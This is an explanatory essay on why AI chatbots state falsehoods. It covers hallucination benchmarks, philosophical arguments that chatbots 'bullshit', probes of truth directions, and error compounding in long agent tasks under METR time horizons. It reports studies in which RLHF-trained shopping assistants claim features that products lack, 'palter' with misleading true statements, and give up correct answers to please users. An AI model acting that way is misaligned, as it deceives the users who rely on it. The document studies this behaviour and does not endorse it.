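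The exact percentages are uncertain. In a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the checking system caught 78% of the fake citations, and 22% of the citations it flagged were not fake. The language model that did part of the checking also became more likely to label citations fake partway through the study. None of the models tested was close to the best of 2026, so we can't infer from these rates how often current chatbots invent sources.

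### How often do current models state falsehoods?

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) uses the kind of grading that Kalai and colleagues want. Its factual questions cover law, health, business, software and other fields. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower a model's score.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score was 46. The other figures in this table are approximate and are calculated from the published scores.

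| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | 5% | 22% |
| Partial answers or no answer | 37% | 10% |
| "Hallucination rate" | 11% | 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Claude answered more questions correctly than Gemini, but it also stated more than four times as many falsehoods. An ordinary benchmark would rank Claude first. With a penalty of three points per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, Claude would score close to zero and Gemini about 45.

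The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including refusals, so Claude's 69% doesn't mean that 69% of its answers were false. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but a low rate doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model that refused every question would score 0%.

Models have improved considerably on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so comparing scores from then and now probably understates the improvement.

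Chatbots can still make many errors on everyday questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven popular chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Across all the questions, which also covered candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

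The error rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and got similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

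Voting deadlines differ between states and change from one election to the next, so a model's training data may include many dates that were correct for another state or election. Rarity is probably not the main problem, since many websites publish these deadlines.

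## Do models distinguish truth from plausibility?

Someone who gives a voter the wrong registration deadline may be mistaken or lying, or may have said the first date that sounded right without caring whether it was. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called talk that is indifferent to truth "bullshit" in a 1986 essay, and other philosophers have since applied the word to chatbots. Whether it fits depends partly on whether anything inside a model separates true statements from those that merely sound true, which researchers can test.

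Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, illustrates bullshit with a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Frankfurt considered bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying, because a liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to contradict it, while a bullshitter ignores it. Bullshit can happen to be true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that bullshitters may not want to deceive anyone about the facts, but always try to deceive people about their "enterprise", meaning what they are up to.

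### The argument that chatbots bullshit

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that Frankfurt's term "bullshit" describes ChatGPT better than "hallucination" does. By their definitions, which Wyatt sets out in *Output first*, an utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. It is "hard" bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his aims, and "soft" bullshit otherwise.

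They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, so it is indifferent to truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that resembles a person's. Such text is often true, but only because people often write true things. Whether the output is also hard bullshit depends on whether imitating a person counts as intending to mislead. The three also think "hallucination" wrongly suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. Because the same process produces its right and wrong answers, they consider both bullshit.

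A chatbot's lack of intentions or concern for truth doesn't settle whether its answers depend on what is true. A thermometer has no intentions, but its readings follow the temperature. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, makes a related comparison with scientific instruments. Mallory holds that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless and that users engage in a kind of make-believe when they treat them as statements, but that users can still learn about the world from them.

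#### Does post-training reward truth?

The case where models have intentions depends on what training selects for, and the three philosophers mostly describe pretraining. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of their argument, also mentions that human trainers later judge the model's outputs. According to Wyatt, David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan object that it is misleading to call models fine-tuned for correctness wholly indifferent to the truth, because they appear to track it.

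*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that post-training makes the problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds of answer they rate highly. In the paper's view, these ratings measure fluency, helpfulness and tone, so training replaces the goal of truth with that of satisfying people.

This is too strong as a general claim, because post-training does reward truth, though only as far as a person or program checks it. A rater who notices an error can mark it down, and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program marks down wrong results automatically. But a rater who doesn't look up a source can't mark it down for being invented, as with the fake citations in Naboulsi's study.

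#### Does a model assert anything?

Bullshitting also seems to require a speaker. Fisher points out that wind whistling through trees isn't telling anyone to be quiet, even if it sounds like "shh". If a model has no intentions, it may not be saying anything either, and calling it a bullshitter would be a category mistake.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert something only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement. A model tuned for correctness may meet it but still fails the second. If they are right, the tuned model asserts nothing, but its function may include describing the world correctly, which the bullshit argument denies.

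Gunkel and Coghlan avoid the question of speakers by judging only the output. Wyatt builds on this by defining bullshit as an assertion that is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. Wyatt's examples are a ChatGPT list of five recent philosophy articles, none of which existed, and a report by Claude that found real flaws in a draft paper. Under the original argument, both are bullshit, but Wyatt's definition applies only to the list, which is closer to how people use the word. Wyatt deliberately leaves aside why a model produced the list, but a developer would need to know that to prevent another one.

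*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) argues that the earlier replies don't fully meet the original argument on its own terms. It answers that argument with philosophical accounts of what artefacts are for, and adds that the word "bullshit" has been counterproductive in debates about AI in education.

Fisher makes the dispute easier to test by defining "mindless bullshitting" as a model answering a factual question without having assessed the content for truth or falsity. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. It described a garden party in the summer of 1992 with photographers present. Given the same prompt a month later, it replied that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers, though she couldn't confirm it. She argues that checking against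 outside sources would end mindless bullshitting even if the sources were poor, because false answers would then come from unreliable checking rather than from no checking.

Fisher writes that, as far as anyone knows, models assess how probable words are and not whether sentences are true. Research on models' internal workings suggests that these two tasks are harder to separate than Fisher implies.

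### Evidence that models encode truth

We have reason to expect pretraining to teach models something about truth. Much of the training text comes from people reporting facts, and a model that can tell which continuation is true will often predict their next words better.

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models to answer questions and then estimate the probability that their answers were true. The larger models' estimates were fairly well calibrated when the questions had a suitable format. The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. The models did this well on familiar kinds of question, and the ability partly carried over to new kinds, though the predictions were less well calibrated there.

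Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for truth in the models' internal numbers, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." The usual method is a linear probe. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes at the end of a sentence, and let $\mu$ be the average of these lists over the training sentences. The probe estimates

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (h - \mu)}},$$

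where researchers fit the weights $w$ to sentences labelled true or false. If $h$ is a point in space, $w$ is a direction, and true sentences lie further along it than false ones. Marks and Tegmark found that such a "truth direction" worked across topics and sentence structures.

Hadas Orgad and colleagues then applied probes to models' own answers. In some cases a model encoded the right answer but consistently gave a wrong one. When the researchers generated many answers to a question and used a probe to choose among them, accuracy rose, especially on questions the model usually got wrong. But a probe fitted to one kind of task often failed on another.

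#### Is the probe detecting truth?

True sentences about familiar topics are usually also likely. "Paris is in France" is far more common online than "Paris is in Japan", so a probe could tell them apart without detecting truth. Negated sentences are a better test, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true even though Paris and Australia are only weakly associated.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored how well each probe ranked true sentences above false ones, using the same discrimination measure as Rabanser and colleagues, where guessing gives 0.5.

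In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe fitted to plain sentences was nearly perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, it scored close to zero on negated sentences because it nearly always rated the false sentence above the true one, as we would expect if the early layers had encoded the association between Paris and France but had not yet processed the word "not". In the middle layers, a probe fitted to the same plain sentences also worked on negated ones, so the model had apparently computed something closer to truth than to association by then.

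The signal was weaker when the model had to work something out. In one task, it judged sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On this task and on arithmetic, probes began to work only in later layers, and transfer between tasks declined after a few steps of calculation. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model is recalling facts. The signal also depends on the prompt, since telling the model to assess correctness changed the directions and could improve transfer to other factual tasks.

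More capable models may distinguish truth from plausibility better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the probe, and tests models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, its probes worked well with simple logical changes but less well on harder sets of questions. Those questions cover more topics and can be ambiguous, so it is unclear what caused the drop.

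#### Do probes work on new kinds of falsehood?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more broadly in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote or collected five types of statement, whose truth depended on definitions, facts about the world, logic, a work of fiction, or ethical judgement. A probe fitted to any one type worked well on the others.

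Probes fitted to ordinary truths scored about 0.55 at telling sycophantic answers from honest ones, barely better than guessing. In a sycophantic answer, a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. To collect these, the researchers asked science and mathematics questions twice. The second time, the prompt came from an invented user who claimed expertise, such as a mathematics PhD from Berkeley, and stated a preferred answer. The researchers counted the reply as a lie if the model switched to that answer.

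A probe fitted to all the data types together did well on each, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have several truth directions, some general and some specific to one kind of statement, and that a probe fitted to one kind finds a mixture of these directions.

Post-training seems to have moved sycophantic answers further from ordinary falsehoods. Probes fitted to ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the pretrained version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Alternatively, some of these answers may not have been lies. A person unsure about a mathematics problem might sincerely change her mind on hearing that a mathematician disagrees, and a model could likewise treat the user's expertise as evidence.

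A direction that a probe can read may play no part in producing the model's answers. When the researchers pushed the model's internal numbers along directions specific to one kind of truth, it became more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Pushing them along the general truth direction made performance slightly worse.

### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced one mechanism that affects what a model says. They approximated Claude 3.5 Haiku with a version whose parts are easier to interpret, then followed how its "features" (patterns of activity that tend to go with a recognisable concept) influenced each other and the answer.

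When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and leads the model to decline. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar names, suppress this group. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name triggered this suppression and the model answered "basketball". The model declined to answer for Michael Batkin, an invented name, because nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

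The same failure can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. The model probably recognized his name well enough to suppress the refusal but couldn't recall any of his papers. It still had to continue the text, and a well-known paper from his field was a likely continuation.

So this model had a mechanism that partly assessed whether it could answer, contrary to the picture of pure word prediction. But the mechanism responds to how familiar the name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the particular fact. It should fail most often for people and works that are well known but whose details are rare in the training text. The evidence comes from a few examples in one model released in 2024, and the researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation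 for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### When a model's statements depart from its beliefs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea of indifference into a number. For each statement, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to its being true when asked a multiple-choice question. Let $y$ be 1 if the model then tells a user that it is true and 0 if it says it is false. The Bullshit Index is

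$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs for statements the model calls true and false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it calls true. The quantity $r$ is the correlation between belief and statement.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the others false, the index is about 0.05. If it does the opposite, the index is the same, because a consistent liar's statements also depend on its beliefs. If it calls only the first and last true, the statements it calls true and those it calls false have the same average belief, so the index is 1. A model that sincerely reports false beliefs scores low, so the index also separates honest mistakes from bullshit.

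Liang and colleagues simulated a shop in which an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. For the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios, they varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted, which gave 3,600 cases. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the product had the feature.

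| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After RLHF, the share of replies that got the top satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80%, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Positive claims increased most where the model's estimated belief was low. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

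RLHF also increased "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Shoppers made worse choices when an answer contained paltering, and the estimated loss nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the paper's scale. On a broader benchmark covering 100 kinds of assistant, paltering and three other forms of bullshit increased by only about 8 to 10%.

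Asking models to reason before answering didn't reliably help. For GPT-4o-mini, it raised empty rhetoric by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%. Both are much harder to judge than whether a product has a feature. A language model did the labelling, and the people who labelled a sample for comparison hardly agreed with one another, so these results are less trustworthy than those for the product claims in the table.

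This study uses the model's answer to another question, in another format, as a measure of "internal belief", so the index strictly measures disagreement between two kinds of output, not the model's internal state. The experiment also used small models and a reward for immediate customer satisfaction. It shows what such a reward can do to a model, but not how much current chatbots have changed in the same way.

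### Is the gap in knowing or in saying?

Even after RLHF, the shop assistant claimed a feature more often when the product had it than when it didn't, which doesn't fit with complete indifference to truth. But the specifications were in its prompt, so its claims could have depended on the truth much more than they did.

Some falsehoods arise because the model lacks the relevant fact, such as a birthday that never appeared in its training text. No probe can recover such a date. The useful remedies are to supply the fact, for instance through a search, or to get the model to decline to answer. Rewarding honesty more strongly wouldn't supply the date, but it could make the model more likely to decline for lack of it.

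In the simulated shop, more facts would have helped little where the assistant had already encoded that a product lacked the feature, because the problem was that its answers didn't reflect this information. That favours changing what training rewards, for example by having raters check claims against the specifications or by judging an answer after the customer has tried the product. The small models in Datta and colleagues' letter-counting tests also failed to use information they encoded, but no one had rewarded them for pleasing a customer. For failures like theirs, letting the model write out its reasoning is a more natural remedy than changing its rewards.

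The wrong answer about Karpathy's papers involved both gaps, because the model apparently couldn't recall anything he had written and didn't decline to answer. Either a search or a refusal mechanism that responded to the particular fact instead of the name could have prevented the false answer.

Users can sometimes tell which kind of gap they face by changing the prompt, as Jo did with the car-wash question. If the model stays wrong under every wording they try, it may lack the knowledge, or they may not have found the right wording yet.

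Probes could serve as lie detectors, warning users when a model's answer departs from what it encodes. They would do little for facts the model lacks, and Ying and colleagues' results suggest that a probe trained only on ordinary facts would miss most sycophantic answers. Adding sycophantic examples worked in that study, but developers would still need to test whether the probe detected kinds of dishonesty absent from its training data.

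## Do small errors multiply over long tasks?

An agent that repairs a program may take hundreds of steps, most of which build on earlier ones. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that small errors would pile up over a long output until it was almost certainly wrong. One of his slides had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Language models are autoregressive because they produce each token from the ones before it.) If each step fails with probability $e$ and nothing gets repaired, all $n$ steps succeed with probability

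$$(1-e)^n.$$

An error rate of 1% leaves a 37% chance of success after 100 steps and about a 0.004% chance after 1,000.

The same formula is more encouraging when errors are already rare. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the number of steps a model can complete with probability $s$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}.$$

A model that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row without an error. If its error rate falls to 0.1%, it has the same chance of completing 693. On a benchmark of single steps, this tenfold gain would appear as a small rise in accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%.

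LeCun's argument assumes that errors are independent, that every error is fatal, and that nothing gets repaired. Each of these assumptions is doubtful.

The agreement between repeated runs suggests that errors cluster in particular tasks, which would mean they are not independent. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the rest. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 100 steps without an error 57% of the time, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 1% chance of error.

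Most imperfections are also harmless. A clumsy variable name doesn't break a program, and a sentence can usually continue in several acceptable ways. If each token had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of making the answer wrong, fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers would be right, but reasoning models often write more than 5,000 tokens and still reach the right answer.

Finally, agents can repair mistakes. A coding agent can run its program and fix a bug that makes it crash. If it catches and fixes 90% of its errors, a 1% error rate per step is effectively 0.1%, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. One system used voting at every step to complete a puzzle of more than a million steps without an error. But an agent can't undo every action or fix a mistake it doesn't detect.

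### Ord's half-life model

Steps are hard to count in real work, so METR's time horizons measure task length by how long people take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced these horizons. For most tasks, METR estimates the human time by paying professionals to attempt the task and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent about six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and reads the time horizon off the curve.

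The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task is always the same, given success so far. The minutes are those a person would need, not those on the agent's clock. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and time horizons at two success rates $p$ and $q$ are related by

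$$T_p = T_q \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln q}.$$

A constant hazard would arise if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them ruined the whole. A constant hazard would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work may fail at two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

Ord checked the formula against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard rate would give 19 minutes at 80%, which he considers close enough given the noise in the data.

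*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's latest results, in which public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success on tasks with checkable answers. If the risk of failure per minute stayed constant throughout a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

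Success rates for people didn't fit the constant-hazard model. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard they would have succeeded about 0.4% of the time at 12 hours. They still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, but it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of every hour and a half.) People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the data may mix stronger and weaker people.

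### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1, falls during the task if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. The estimated $k$ was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and hardly changed as models improved. It was about 0.37 for people.

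A lower $k$ raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. A model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 54-hour tasks 35% of the time if $k$ were 0.6, compared with 25% if the hazard were constant. The table covers higher success rates. Its last column uses a log-logistic curve, the kind METR fits, with a slope that makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

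| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, $k$ = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 16 minutes |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but the 99% horizons they predict differ by a factor of more than ten here and 20 in Ord's comparison. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", and METR doesn't report them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

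#### Why the curve can't settle it

A curve of this kind can fall even if the agent doesn't become safer as it works. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% chance of failure per hour and the other half a constant 50% chance. The agent completes 74.5% of one-hour tasks and 61.5% of two-hour tasks. On average, then, 25.5% of attempts fail in the first hour and 17% of the remaining attempts fail in the second. The average failure rate falls because most of the attempts that survive the first hour are at the easier tasks.

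Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao later proved that it is a general problem. In Zhao's framework, METR's curves set a lower limit on the within-task value of $k$ but no upper limit, so they can't rule out a hazard that rises during every task. When he simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the usual fit gave a $k$ of 0.53, close to the value Ord had found persuasive.

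Repeated runs contain more information. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The share of one-hour tasks that an agent passes twice should then equal the share of two-hour tasks that it passes once. More generally, if $S_2(t)$ is the chance of succeeding in both of two runs,

$$S_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t).$$

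If the hazard falls during a task, an agent's chance of completing two one-hour tasks equals its chance of completing a single task longer than two hours, because it has to get through the riskier early part twice. If the hazard rises, the equivalent single task is shorter than two hours.

Zhao's method rests on several assumptions, none of which METR's data can confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. For some tests, this has to hold only between runs that METR launched at different times.
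- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- METR's decisions to repeat or exclude runs had nothing to do with how they turned out, and the choice of tasks for the analysis doesn't distort the comparison.
- Success against task length follows a log-logistic curve.
- A one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one.

Under these assumptions, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For all five leading models in METR's older dataset, the 95% intervals from runs in different batches included only hazards that rise on average. The horizon for four successes in a row also suggests a rising hazard. It is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one success, whereas a constant hazard within tasks would make it four times shorter.

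The results from the newer dataset are less clear. Three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in this way gave the same result. But none of ten leading models gave it when he used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. He also didn't correct for testing so many models and specifications. Even if the result holds up, it could mean that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time it takes a person, rather than that agents get worse as they work. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to distinguish these two explanations.

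This matters for deciding what to fix, but not for predicting success on an unfamiliar task of a given length, which depends only on the overall curve. If agents go wrong more often late in a task, shorter assignments and fresh starts should help. If some tasks are simply harder for the agent than others, finding out which ones it can do is more useful. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, suggest that differences between tasks are large. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

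### Models that see their own errors

Sinha and colleagues ran the kind of experiment needed to answer Zhao's question, though with a much simpler task. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, and added the number to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or know any facts beyond the list, so the researchers could lengthen the task without making any step harder.

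The tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

The researchers judged each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, so an old mistake didn't count again. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. This may have been because the conversation was getting longer, or because the models were imitating their own mistakes.

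Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by rewriting the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call "self-conditioning". This makes sense for a system that has learned to continue text, since a transcript full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum.

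Larger models completed many more turns. The largest, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models tested reasoned before each answer. At turn 100, they were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They also couldn't see their reasoning from earlier turns, and what they wrote didn't refer back to their old answers. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that didn't reason, while telling them to check their answers only partly fixed the problem.

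Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one fatal error per 10,000 additions.

Adding numbers is much easier than running a project, and a model can add them in any order, but the researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks, including GAIA. Their results undermine the idea of a fixed error rate, because the rate rose as errors accumulated and also depended on whether the model reasoned and on what the scaffold kept in its context.

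### Measurements from 2026

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, most of them small or old by 2026 standards, and measured how their success rates fell as tasks took more steps. In one task, an agent followed a hidden chain of links, using a tool to see where each one led. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with chains of two or four links, but its success rate was 67% with eight and 27% with 16. Qwen2.5-72B's rate dropped from 87% with eight links to 13% with 16. If its error rate per link had stayed constant, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16.

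Averaged over long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Some of this drop may come from one mistake being carried forward, because an agent that has lost track of an account balance will probably keep reporting wrong balances. Mittal also found that success fell faster when the agents saw only a shortened history. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting the history helped, but their models needed to remember only the running total. Agents that need details from earlier steps can lose them when a scaffold trims the context.

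Mittal concludes that failure is mathematically certain on long enough tasks, but this is true only if errors go unrepaired. Some of the paper's projections are also puzzling. For example, Mittal projects 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%. The higher figure would make sense as an average over very reliable and very unreliable combinations of model and task, in which case averaging again hides important differences.

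Results from real work show a gentler decline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, coding agents completed without help 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant hazard, doubling the length squares the success rate, so the second figure would have been about 21%. The type of work made a bigger difference than the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

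### What time horizons leave out

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the 2019 to 2025 trend calculated by METR (2026). If the faster pace continued and the hazard (the risk of failure at each moment) stayed constant throughout a task, models would reach 80% success on 27-hour tasks about six months after reaching 50%, and 99% about 22 months after reaching 50%. If the hazard instead fell during a task, following a Weibull curve with a $k$ of 0.6, going from 50% to 99% would take about three years.

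The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

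Equal multiples of human time can represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, and most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The people METR times resemble new hires who don't know the project, so an experienced employee might need far less time. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences from real work, which includes automatic scoring, no other agents, and very few tasks that punish mistakes. The last difference matters for compounding because a mistake that delays an agent by a few minutes on a test may destroy a company's customer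 records in real use.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR's benchmark with real work at AI companies. It estimates that the time horizon at 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap comes from the people METR timed, because an expert can do some of the tasks up to ten times faster, but that wouldn't account for all of it.

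METR has begun to test work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge, and the researchers considered none of them useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

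A time horizon doesn't measure reliability across large batches of separate jobs either. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could solve them in parallel. But LeCun's calculation still applies when every answer must be right. If a model gets each problem right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of getting all 1,000 right.

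## Can repetition and voting remove the errors?

The simplest way to spend more computing power on errors is to run a model several times and take the most common answer. Models A and B are both right 90% of the time, but A's failures are repeatable and B's are random. A majority of five runs of B is wrong only if at least three of them fail, so it is right with probability

$$0.9^5 + 5 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.991.$$

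Five runs of A succeed together or fail together, so A stays at 90% however many runs vote.

Most real tasks are somewhere between these extremes. As the number of votes grows, the answer that the model gives most often becomes more likely to win. The right answer can win with less than half of the votes. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 20 wrong answers, a large vote will almost always be right. But if all its errors are the same wrong answer, a vote of five is right only 32% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 2%. Voting can therefore turn a task that the model sometimes gets right into one that it nearly always gets wrong. Averaging probabilities, as Hägele and colleagues did, doesn't reduce the repeatable part of the error.

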